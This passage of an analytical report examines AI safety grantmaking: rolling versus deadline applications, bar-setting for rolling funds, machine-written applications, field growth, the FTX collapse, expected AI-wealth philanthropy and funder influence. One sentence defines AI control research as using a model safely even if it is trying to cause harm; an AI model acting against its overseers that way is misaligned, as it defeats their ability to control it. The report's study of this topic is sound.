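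Without deadlines, the Antarctic and Arctic research programmes each received an estimated 123 to 128 fewer proposals. The share of proposals rated "fair" fell by 4 to 9 percentage points and the share rated "underperforming" fell by one point, but the share with top ratings did not change consistently. Applicants also asked for $265,000 to $294,000 more, perhaps because people with small projects were less likely to apply.

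This is the strongest evidence that dropping deadlines itself reduces the number of proposals, but it covers only two of the 12 programmes they considered. They picked those two because the match was good in the earlier years, before looking at what happened afterwards. Each had only six or seven comparison programmes, and the analysis had no significance tests.

More data should come from the NSF's decision in August 2026 to accept core research proposals at any time. But Granted AI (2026) notes that the core research budget has shrunk and that the NSF has cut the number of reviewers per proposal from three to two. These changes will make another simple before-and-after comparison even harder to interpret.

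### Deadlines and procrastination

The obvious explanation for the fall is that people put off work that has no deadline. One scientist told Fox and colleagues that proposals to other funders took six to nine months, while an NSF proposal without a deadline took two years. Some university grants offices also seemed to give priority to proposals with deadlines. When scientists complained that they had lost the motivation of a deadline, Alex Isern, who ran the 2015 trial, replied that they now had "365 deadlines a year", according to the Geological Society.

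Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published the best-known experiments on deadlines in 2002. In one, they paid people to proofread three texts. People with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, followed by people who set their own deadlines, then people with a single deadline at the end. In a university course, students with evenly spaced deadlines got better grades than students who could hand in everything at the end.

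Later work makes these results less convincing. Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman gave people a similar task, alphabetising words, and found that separate deadlines made them less likely to finish. They also reanalysed the course data and found no difference in the grades for the assignments themselves, where a deadline should have mattered most.

The experiments also compare different kinds of deadlines, whereas a funder has to choose between a deadline and none. One large trial tested that choice in a survey of 2,133 people. A one-week deadline got slightly fewer replies than no deadline, perhaps because people without one answered at once to get the survey out of the way. In another trial, a two-day deadline got more replies than asking for an answer in "the coming weeks". A short grant form may be closer to a survey than to a long NSF proposal, so a small funder shouldn't assume that a deadline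 will bring in more applications.

### How much of this applies to small grants

Most NSF applicants already have a salary, so they can put off a proposal for a year and still pay their rent. Independent researchers usually can't, so the prospect of running out of money should lead them to apply even if the funder sets no deadline. This could be one reason why the LTFF's applications rose after it dropped its rounds.

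Discouraging applications also saves applicants less time when the form is short. If an application takes *h* hours and a share *s* of applications succeed, then:

hours spent by all applicants per grant = *h* ÷ *s*

The NSF funded 26% of proposals in 2021. If each took 100 hours to write, applicants spent about 385 hours for every grant awarded. With a two-hour form and the LTFF's 19% success rate in 2023 and early 2024, they would spend about 11 hours. The NSF had good reason to want fewer proposals, but a fund that makes $30,000 grants could receive many more applications before the lost time seriously harmed the field.

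The funders also want different things. The NSF's reviewers had too much to read, so a 56% fall in applications would be a success there. The same fall would be a failure for the Transformative AI Fund, which wants more people to try starting something. One organisation that Fox and colleagues interviewed wanted more proposals, so it dropped its deadlines to avoid discouraging people who had missed them.

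### Setting a bar when applications come one at a time

In a round with a deadline, the manager can rank the applications by quality and fund them from the top until the money runs out. The manager of a rolling fund has to decide on each application without knowing what will arrive next month. If the bar is too low, the fund runs out of money early, and if it is too high, there is money left at the end of the year.

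Suppose a fund has $600,000 for the year and every grant costs $50,000, so it can make 12. It gets 10 applications a month, and evaluators give each a score that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The table shows what the fund can expect under different systems.

| System | Grants | Average score | Total score | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 12 of 120, once a year | 12 | 94.6 | 1,135 | $0 |
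| Best 3 of 30, every quarter | 12 | 93.5 | 1,123 | $0 |
| Best 1 of 10, every month | 12 | 90.9 | 1,091 | $0 |
| Rolling, fixed bar of 80 | 12, all by about June | 90 | 1,080 | $0 |
| Rolling, fixed bar of 90 | about 11 | 95 | about 1,020 | $65,000 |
| Rolling, fixed bar of 95 | about 6 | 97.5 | 585 | $300,000 |

A bar of 90 will leave some money unspent, even though on average 12 of the 120 applications will pass it and the fund can afford 12. In some years fewer than 12 will pass, and the fund can't make up for that by funding more than 12 in other years.

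The manager can do better by changing the bar as the year goes on:

bar = 100 × (1 − grants the fund can still afford ÷ applications still expected)

If the fund has made five grants by the end of March, it can afford seven more from about 90 applications, so the bar rises to 92.2. If it has made only one, the bar falls to 87.8. Moving the bar uses the money well but is hard on applicants, because a project that scores 90 is rejected in the first case and funded in the second. One NSF programme director faced with this problem was careful not to spend everything on the first few groups of proposals, while another told reviewers to fund good ones as they came in.

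Whether it is worse to set the bar too low or too high depends on how much better the best projects are than the rest. If the score measures how much good a project does, a fund with a bar of 80 does only 5% less good than it would with a yearly round. With a bar of 95 it does almost 50% less, at least until it spends the remaining money.

But suppose two applications a year are worth 10 points each, all the others are worth 1, and evaluators always give those two the highest scores. The yearly round now gets 30 points. With a bar of 80, the fund will on average receive only one of the two before its money runs out, and gets 21. With a bar of 95, it funds both and gets 24, with $300,000 unspent.

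EA Funds expects most of the Transformative AI Fund's grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal, which is a reason to keep money back. It also expects much more money to reach the field soon, which is a reason to spend now, because later donors could pay for next year's good projects. The second reason is stronger if the fund's managers can't tell in advance which projects will be the big successes, since setting a high bar won't help them find those projects.

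The example also suggests that a funder can get most of the benefit of comparing applications without a yearly deadline. Quarterly decisions lower the total score by about 1% and monthly ones by about 4%, and both save applicants months of waiting. Lightcone Commons plans to move from quarterly to monthly decisions. A fund with only two or three applications a month would lose more by deciding monthly.

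This assumes that evaluators can score an application as well on its own as alongside others. One organisation told Fox and colleagues that its reviewers struggled to judge a proposal without others to compare it with, so it gave single proposals to its most experienced people. An NSF reviewer, however, found it easier to be objective about one proposal at a time. A rolling fund can give its evaluators a few old applications, with their scores, for comparison.

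### Who misses out

Short application windows favour people who hear about them early. Lightspeed Grants was open for 30 days, so someone who heard about it from a friend in the fourth week would have had only a few days to write a proposal and find references. Someone with no friends in the field might not have heard of it until it had closed.

Contacts can also help after a deadline. The Long-Term Future Fund (2025) wrote in its last-minute forum post that it would probably still consider applications sent a few days late. People who read the forum knew they had more time, while people who had only seen the official date might have given up. A funder that intends to accept late applications should say so on the application page.

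Rolling applications are easier for outsiders to find, but they may be harder on people with little free time. Someone with a full-time job and young children will usually do the work due this week first, and can put off a proposal with no deadline indefinitely. Several scientists told Fox and colleagues that they worried about early-career researchers for this reason.

The NSF's data don't show this happening. The shares of women, ethnic minorities and early-career scientists among applicants hardly changed after the NSF dropped its deadlines, and Charalambakis reports the same for biology in 2024. In two of the analyses, proposals did come from fewer institutions, but the total number of proposals had also fallen. All of these applicants already knew about the NSF, and most had a university to help them, so the data can't show how dropping deadlines affects someone who has never met a grantmaker.

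Rolling funds can also favour insiders. One scientist timed proposals for when the NSF still had money to spend, which is only possible for people who know or can guess when that is. A fund can fix this by publishing how much money it has left and how strong an application currently needs to be.

### Machine-written applications

AI tools can fill in a grant form in minutes, so applying to every open fund takes little effort. An always-open programme is more exposed to this because it has no closing date. A deadline stops applications after a set date, but any number can still arrive on the last day.

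The harm done by weak AI-assisted applications depends on how easily evaluators can recognise them. Suppose a fund gets 100 applications a month and spends two hours on each, and AI tools add another 50 that aren't worth funding. If an evaluator can reject each of these in five minutes, they add about four hours of work. If they look good enough to need a full review, they add 100 hours, and other applicants wait longer.

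Lightcone Commons shows its evaluators scores from AI detectors, but these are only partly useful, because a good researcher who writes poor English may use an AI tool to write the form, and a bad proposal can be written without AI. Evaluators who stop trusting the writing will probably rely more on references, which makes it harder for people without contacts to get a grant.

A limit on applications is fairer and doesn't require anyone to guess who wrote what. The NSF's limit of one proposal a year lasted only about three months, and it would be too strict for someone who lives on short grants. A fund could instead let each person have one open application at a time, and ask those who pass a first reading to explain their project in a ten-minute call.

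## How funding affects the size and direction of the field

AI safety research and its funding have both grown quickly, but it is hard to tell how much of the field's growth the funding caused, because AI systems also improved greatly over the same years. That progress would have attracted researchers and donors anyway. Funders' influence on what people study is easier to see, at least when funders set out to create new organisations.

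### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. The table compares this with his estimate for 2022.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, advocacy and other work | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

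These growth rates are probably too high, because McAleese's second count included some organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from his first. He also fitted a curve to the years since 2010, which gave growth of 21% a year in technical staff. That is probably too low, because he assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it is now. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. One commenter thought that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year, in which case technical safety research is falling behind.

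The totals are also rough, because McAleese guessed each organisation's size from its website, LinkedIn and published research. Another commenter noticed that his new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, and estimated from this that the true number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100% higher than the current count, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the difference came from a change in his method.

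The technical list leaves out almost all independent researchers. Only two of its 70 entries are individuals, but the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made 263 grants in a single year, many to people working alone. Nobody seems to have a good count of independent researchers.

Funding grew faster than the number of people. The four main philanthropic funders gave about $117 million for AI safety in 2022, or roughly $290,000 per person in McAleese's count. Manifund's figures for 2025 add up to about $565 million, or $510,000 per person. The comparison is loose, since the 2025 total covers more funders and includes some grants for other catastrophic risks. Many of these people also aren't funded by grants. At least 90 of the 604 technical staff work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI, and another 50 for the UK AI Security Institute.

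Published research has grown faster still, mostly outside the organisations that AI safety funders support. A group with a BlueDot Rapid Grant had an AI model classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. The group counted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to an AI safety organisation or funder that the group tracked, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The group may have missed about a tenth of the links. The model judged papers only by title and abstract, so some of the papers counted may have little to do with catastrophic risk. Even so, most of them probably didn't need an AI safety grant.

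### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By August it had granted an estimated $32 million for AI safety. This included $6.6 million for Redwood Research, $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for Lionel Levine's work on alignment theory at Cornell University. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, spent a little over $70 million on AI safety in all of 2022.

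FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Some of the fund's grantees had been promised money but hadn't received it. Many who had received money after August 11 had to return it, because a bankrupt company's creditors can often reclaim payments it made shortly before it failed. Others had not spent their money in case they lost it later. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a 2023 forum post, recalled that other funders replaced some of the lost grants but not all of them. There doesn't seem to be a full list of the AI safety grants that failed.

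The other large funders didn't replace the lost FTX money in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants across all causes rose from $18.1 million to $42.3 million, but Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety fell to about $46 million. Combined funding from FTX and these two funders was about a quarter lower than in 2022. Open Philanthropy counts all of a multi-year grant in the year it makes it, so its yearly figures fluctuate, and the 2023 fall may not have been a deliberate cut.

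The same commenter thought FTX had worsened the shortage by first encouraging so many people to join the field. In this account, the Future Fund spread money widely, new projects started, and their founders applied to other funders when the money stopped. The commenter also claimed that the fund's bar was low, which is hard to reconcile with its acceptance rate of only about 4% unless most of the applications were very weak.

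The collapse may also have delayed some new organisations. McAleese's list of technical organisations includes 14 founded in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. The dip is consistent with a temporary setback, but the numbers are small, and the 2023 group includes the UK government's institute, which had nothing to do with FTX. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in the same month that FTX failed, also brought new people and money into the field. The collapse clearly hurt grantees, but we can't tell from it how large the field would have been if the money had kept coming.

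### Whether money or people was the limit in 2023

For years, grantmakers had said that they had enough money but too few good projects. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (July 2023) said that this had reversed within a month or two. Its author, who was living on an LTFF grant, based this mostly on conversations with grantmakers.

Whether the field is short of money or good researchers affects what funders and applicants should do. If there is too little money, funders should spend less on training and recruiting people they can't afford to support afterwards, and applicants should ask for less. People with high earning potential might do more good by taking well-paid jobs and donating. If there are too few good researchers, training is one of the best things to fund.

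Some commenters agreed with the post. One who had worked at the research group FAR.AI said it could definitely use more money. Another said Open Philanthropy staff had told them at a conference that the organisation had too few qualified grantmakers to give money away fast enough. A third objected that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its funding bar after the FTX collapse because there was less money in total, which suggested that money was the constraint.

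One way to tell whether a funder was short of money or evaluators is to compare what it would have done with another $100,000 and with another evaluator. The LTFF had already approved grants it couldn't pay for that summer, so another $100,000 would have funded them immediately and another evaluator would have made little difference. Lightspeed Grants was in a similar position, since Habryka saw $15 million to $20 million of good projects and its announced budget was $5 million. Open Philanthropy could have used another evaluator, but it might also have been saving money for later years, so both its staff's view of the queue of applications and the objector's view of the bar could have been right.

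Another commenter compared the two funders' AI safety grants in 2022. Open Philanthropy made 53, averaging about $1.3 million, while the LTFF made 135, averaging $38,000. The commenter similarly concluded that individuals were short of money because Open Philanthropy had too few staff to make many small grants.

The commenter from FAR.AI also thought that organisations were wasting some of their money, for example by keeping it in accounts that paid no interest. An organisation with $5 million in reserve could have earned about $250,000 a year at the rates of the time, enough to fund seven grants of the LTFF's average size.

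### Money from the AI companies' success

The expected supply of money looks very different in 2026. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to American giving across all causes. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion when she wrote, and Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

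According to The Next Web, Ransohoff put the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and its employees at roughly $370 billion. Her lower figure is 10% of that. The table shows how much the result depends on the share donors pay out each year.

| Share of $370 billion paid out | Where the share comes from | Giving a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | The OpenAI Foundation's plan to give $1 billion in 2026 | $1.7 billion |
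| 5% | The legal minimum for a US private foundation | $18.5 billion |
| 10% | Ransohoff's lower estimate | $37 billion |
| 25% | The average for donor-advised funds | $92.5 billion |

A donor-advised fund is an account that gives a donor an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose the charities later. Fortune (2026) reports that these accounts hold more than $300 billion in the US and pay out only about a quarter of it each year. New donors don't have to match that average. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* calls the forecast speculative, because founders and employees may not honour pledges they made before their companies went public, and much of the money could sit in these accounts.

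There are some signs that giving is growing. *What if the third wave is a puddle?*, by a writer generally sceptical of the forecast, says it has become hard to believe in business as usual after Coefficient Giving raised its funding for the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion. But GiveWell recommends global health charities, so this isn't evidence of more money for AI safety.

Ransohoff expects much of the early money to fund efforts to make AI development go well. Even 5% of her lower estimate would be $1.85 billion a year, as much as Manifund expects the 13 funders in its bulletin to give together in 2026.

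### Whether there are enough organisations and evaluators

Several writers think charities can easily use the new money. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that the US already has 1.8 million nonprofits, which use about $600 billion in donations a year. *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* argues that finding uses for another $50 billion won't be hard, since American giving grew by $30 billion in the last year. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* says donors can spend $50 billion a year effectively, and suggests a large programme to develop and supply vaccines.

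These arguments are about charity as a whole. Funders cannot buy more alignment research the way a vaccine programme buys more doses, except perhaps by paying for more computing. EA Funds therefore thinks that AI safety will soon be short of founders and of organisations that can hire people and run projects.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the field has grown to 1,400 people and each costs $400,000 a year, a generous figure that allows for high salaries, offices and computing. Employing all of them would cost $560 million, less than a third of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects funders to give in 2026. The rest has to pay for new people, computing or future years. Companies and governments also already pay some of the 1,400.

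Existing organisations can absorb some additional funding. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* who questioned Coefficient Giving's staff shortage named five groups that could each use another $10 million well. The combined $50 million is 5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI work in 2026. FAR.AI planned to expand its research team from 15 to more than 30 within a year.

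The number of new organisations is harder to interpret. McAleese lists only five technical organisations that started in 2025, a third as many as in 2024. But he published the list before the end of the year, and a new group may take months to attract attention. Hundreds of people applied to Lightspeed Grants and Grantmaking.ai, which suggests that plenty of people in the field want to start something, but funders don't think most of their projects are worth supporting.

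Muehlhauser argues that too few grantmakers are available. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than it planned, and in May 2026 it extended an application deadline because too few people had applied. A colleague had said that candidates needed about six years' experience. Muehlhauser disagreed and named four people who joined his team early in their careers, but a commenter replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. The shortage may therefore depend partly on whom Coefficient Giving is willing to consider.

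Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, doubts that evaluators' hours are the main problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round gives some support for his view. The fund expected its 12 evaluators to spend 30 hours each, and they recommended $63.13 million in grants, or about $175,000 per expected hour.

It is unclear whether it can do so well, and one of those evaluators thought the process was breaking down. Parikh also gives no evidence in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that overlooking important ideas has harmed the field more than slow evaluation has. A funder could test this by giving the same applications to one group of evaluators with one hour and another with ten, then comparing the chosen projects a few years later. No funder seems to have tried this.

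### A dataset of the field's history

In 2026, a LessWrong user published a dataset intended to show how money and research interest have moved between topics. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, important papers and the founding of organisations, each with a date, a topic and a source. The compiler also measured how much attention each topic received by counting the papers in a large preprint archive that matched certain keywords.

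The events in the dataset are a poor guide to how active the field was, because the compiler researched recent years in much more detail. Philosophy and strategy fall from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, but the first figure represents only six of nine events.

The keyword counts depend heavily on the choice of keywords. The interpretability count fell sharply when the compiler stopped searching for "interpretability" on its own, a search that had also matched a lot of ordinary machine learning work.

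The funding figures are the weakest part of the dataset. It lists 79 grants worth $764 million, while the LTFF alone made more than 820 grants. Some entries combine several grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $144 million matches the sum of its yearly totals, so any interpretability grants within those totals probably aren't counted as interpretability funding. The compiler also compares the $160 million that the FTX Future Fund pledged with the $18.7 million it paid for AI safety. The pledge seems to cover all of the fund's causes, so the difference is much larger than AI safety's actual loss.

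### The $1 million for interpretability

The dataset's most striking result is that interpretability gets about 37 times as much research attention as its funding would predict. The compiler calculated this as:

papers on the topic ÷ (papers per dollar across the whole field × dollars for the topic)

The dataset has only about $1.04 million in interpretability grants. A few grants that are easy to find already come to more than that.

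| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Christopher Potts, Stanford University | $743,500 |
| David Bau, Northeastern University | $562,128 |
| Timaeus, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed in 2023 | $455,400 |
| Seven Lightspeed grants with "interpretability" in their names | $412,600 |
| Total | $2,173,628 |

With this total, the ratio falls from 37 to about 18. For interpretability to be an average topic, its grants would have to total about $38 million. The grants may not reach that amount, but they pay for only part of the research. The interpretability company Goodfire raised $50 million from investors, which the compiler counted separately. McAleese lists interpretability as the main topic of Anthropic's 40 safety researchers, whose salaries don't appear in any list of grants, and universities pay many others.

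Attention to interpretability has grown. The compiler's count of interpretability papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, and interpretability is the largest topic in the separate analysis of conference papers, at 28%. But the ratio of 37 mostly reflects which money the compiler recorded, so it is a bad reason for a funder to give interpretability more or for an applicant to claim that the topic is neglected.

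### Government money and philanthropy

The compiler also concluded that governments overtook philanthropists around 2023 as the main source of money for AI safety. Governments are ahead only in the most recent years. Over the whole period, the dataset records about $415 million in philanthropic grants and about $339 million in government money.

Even that probably isn't true, because the compiler had no yearly total from Open Philanthropy after 2024. Manifund's figure for 2025, when the foundation became Coefficient Giving, is $409 million, more than all the government money in the dataset since 2005.

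Most of the government figures are also multi-year budgets. Canada's $36.5 million covers five years and Australia's $19.7 million covers four. The UK AI Security Institute has about £50 million a year, which brings the total for the three to roughly $75 million a year. The other large item is $74 million for a programme run by ARIA, a UK research agency. Even if ARIA had spent all of it in 2025, the four would have come to about $150 million, compared with $565 million from the philanthropic funders.

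Treating whole budgets as grants also distorts the breakdown of funding by topic. The dataset lists $96.7 million for evaluating AI models, and almost four fifths of that is for government institutes in Australia, Canada, the EU and the US. These institutes also do other work, and most of their money pays for their own staff and programmes, so independent researchers can't apply for it.

### How far a few funders decide what people study

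Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of philanthropic grant money in Manifund's figures for 2025, and should provide about 54% in 2026. It also influences grantees through other funders. A commenter on the 2023 post believed that about two thirds of the LTFF's money had come from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) over the years, although the LTFF made its own decisions.

A single grant from a funder as large as Open Philanthropy can change the field. Its spending on technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, and $30 million of that went to OpenAI. In 2019, it gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which studies AI policy.

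The clearest evidence that funders steer the field is Coefficient Giving's search for founders to start kinds of organisation it has already chosen. Muehlhauser's examples in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* include a scorecard for AI companies, more independent auditors, and ways to verify that countries or companies are keeping agreements. If one of these organisations opens next year, it will be hard to dispute that the funder caused it to exist.

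It is harder to show that funders have pushed people away from other topics. One critic of AI safety funding estimates that grantmaking teams have four people with a research background for every political advocate, and thinks this is why they fund so many policy papers and so little lobbying for the ideas in them. This is plausible, but advocacy is also legally harder for many charities to fund, so teams with more advocates could show the same pattern.

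The timing of grants doesn't show whether funding drew researchers into AI governance. Grants for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, according to the LessWrong dataset, which apparently excludes grants to CSET. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. The money came first, so it may have attracted the researchers. But ChatGPT's release in between made governments want advice about AI, which would have had a similar effect.

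In other cases the research came before the funding. Chris Olah and his colleagues published influential work on circuits, the small groups of neurons that carry out particular tasks in a network, in March 2020. Open Philanthropy's large call for technical research came five years later, and Schmidt Sciences' interpretability call came a year after that. Research on training models with human feedback no longer needs charitable funding, because companies adopted the method for their products. The number of papers matching keywords for it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

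Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $25.4 million between 2021 and 2023, and by 2023 Redwood had set out a research programme on AI control, which means using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The funding came before the topic, but Redwood's researchers chose the topic themselves. Control still accounts for only nine of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference analysis, and it might barely exist as a topic if no funder had been willing to support a single organisation for years.

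Funders have tried to reduce their own influence by using more evaluators and holding open calls. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process spreads decisions among several evaluators, but most of the fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn. Open calls let researchers propose their own methods, but the funder picks the topics. Funds that accept applications on any topic at any time give applicants the most freedom, but these funds are small.

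Some people would rather have a few funders who understand the subject than many who don't. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* argues, in its author's comments, that large amounts of public money would attract people whose work only looked like alignment research. They would soon outnumber everyone else and judge one another's papers and grant proposals. Cancer research can survive this because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment has no comparable test.

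A commenter replied that machine learning is huge and largely publicly funded but still makes progress, perhaps because researchers can quickly test whether an idea works. If so, the danger is greater in theoretical alignment research than in interpretability, where researchers can check many claims by experiment. Another commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* had talked to funders and thought they mostly relied on superficial signs of quality anyway, so spreading the money more evenly might not be much worse. Neither side had data comparing the results of expert and non-expert grantmaking.

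### Money from AI companies and their shareholders

Some safety research depends on the companies whose products it studies. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the conference safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Companies also pay for outside research, for example through the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, and can choose its topics. The fund has made $9.2 million in grants, mostly to test models for biological, cyber and similar risks. These topics are important, but companies are also more comfortable with them than with research on whether they should stop training larger models.

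A company can influence research by suppressing results, but also by funding questions it likes, giving friendly researchers better access to its models, or hiring them. An applicant can reduce the risk of suppression by checking whether a grant lets the funder delay or edit publications. The influence of access and hiring is harder to avoid, because interpretability researchers often need a company's help to study its best models, and many would like to work there.

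The Next Web reports that Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, doesn't want AI companies to regulate themselves and sees philanthropy as a way to pay for public goods until regulators are ready. But philanthropists have ties to the companies. The OpenAI Foundation's assets are mostly OpenAI shares, and an OpenAI co-founder runs its work on AI resilience. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the donors behind Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, also invested.

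None of this shows that shareholders have biased the research they fund. Tallinn's stated priorities for grants include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, which would probably reduce the value of his shares. A foundation whose money comes from OpenAI shares might still hesitate to fund research that could seriously damage the company, and outsiders would find it hard to notice if it avoided such grants.

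Having several funders makes a research group less dependent on any one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main funders and says that diverse funding lets the group work with AI companies and governments while staying independent. The announcement doesn't give each funder's share, so it's unclear how much of its budget FAR.AI would lose if one withdrew. The five are Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and CSET. Two of them are linked, since CSET was started with Open Philanthropy's money.

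The new money that Ransohoff expects would increase this dependence, since nearly all of it would come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If the value of AI companies fell sharply, many donors would have less to give at the same time. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when FTX failed and the field lost a large funder in a few days. Having five funders would do little to protect a grantee if all five depended on AI shares. The grantee would be safer with some government or university money and several months of savings.
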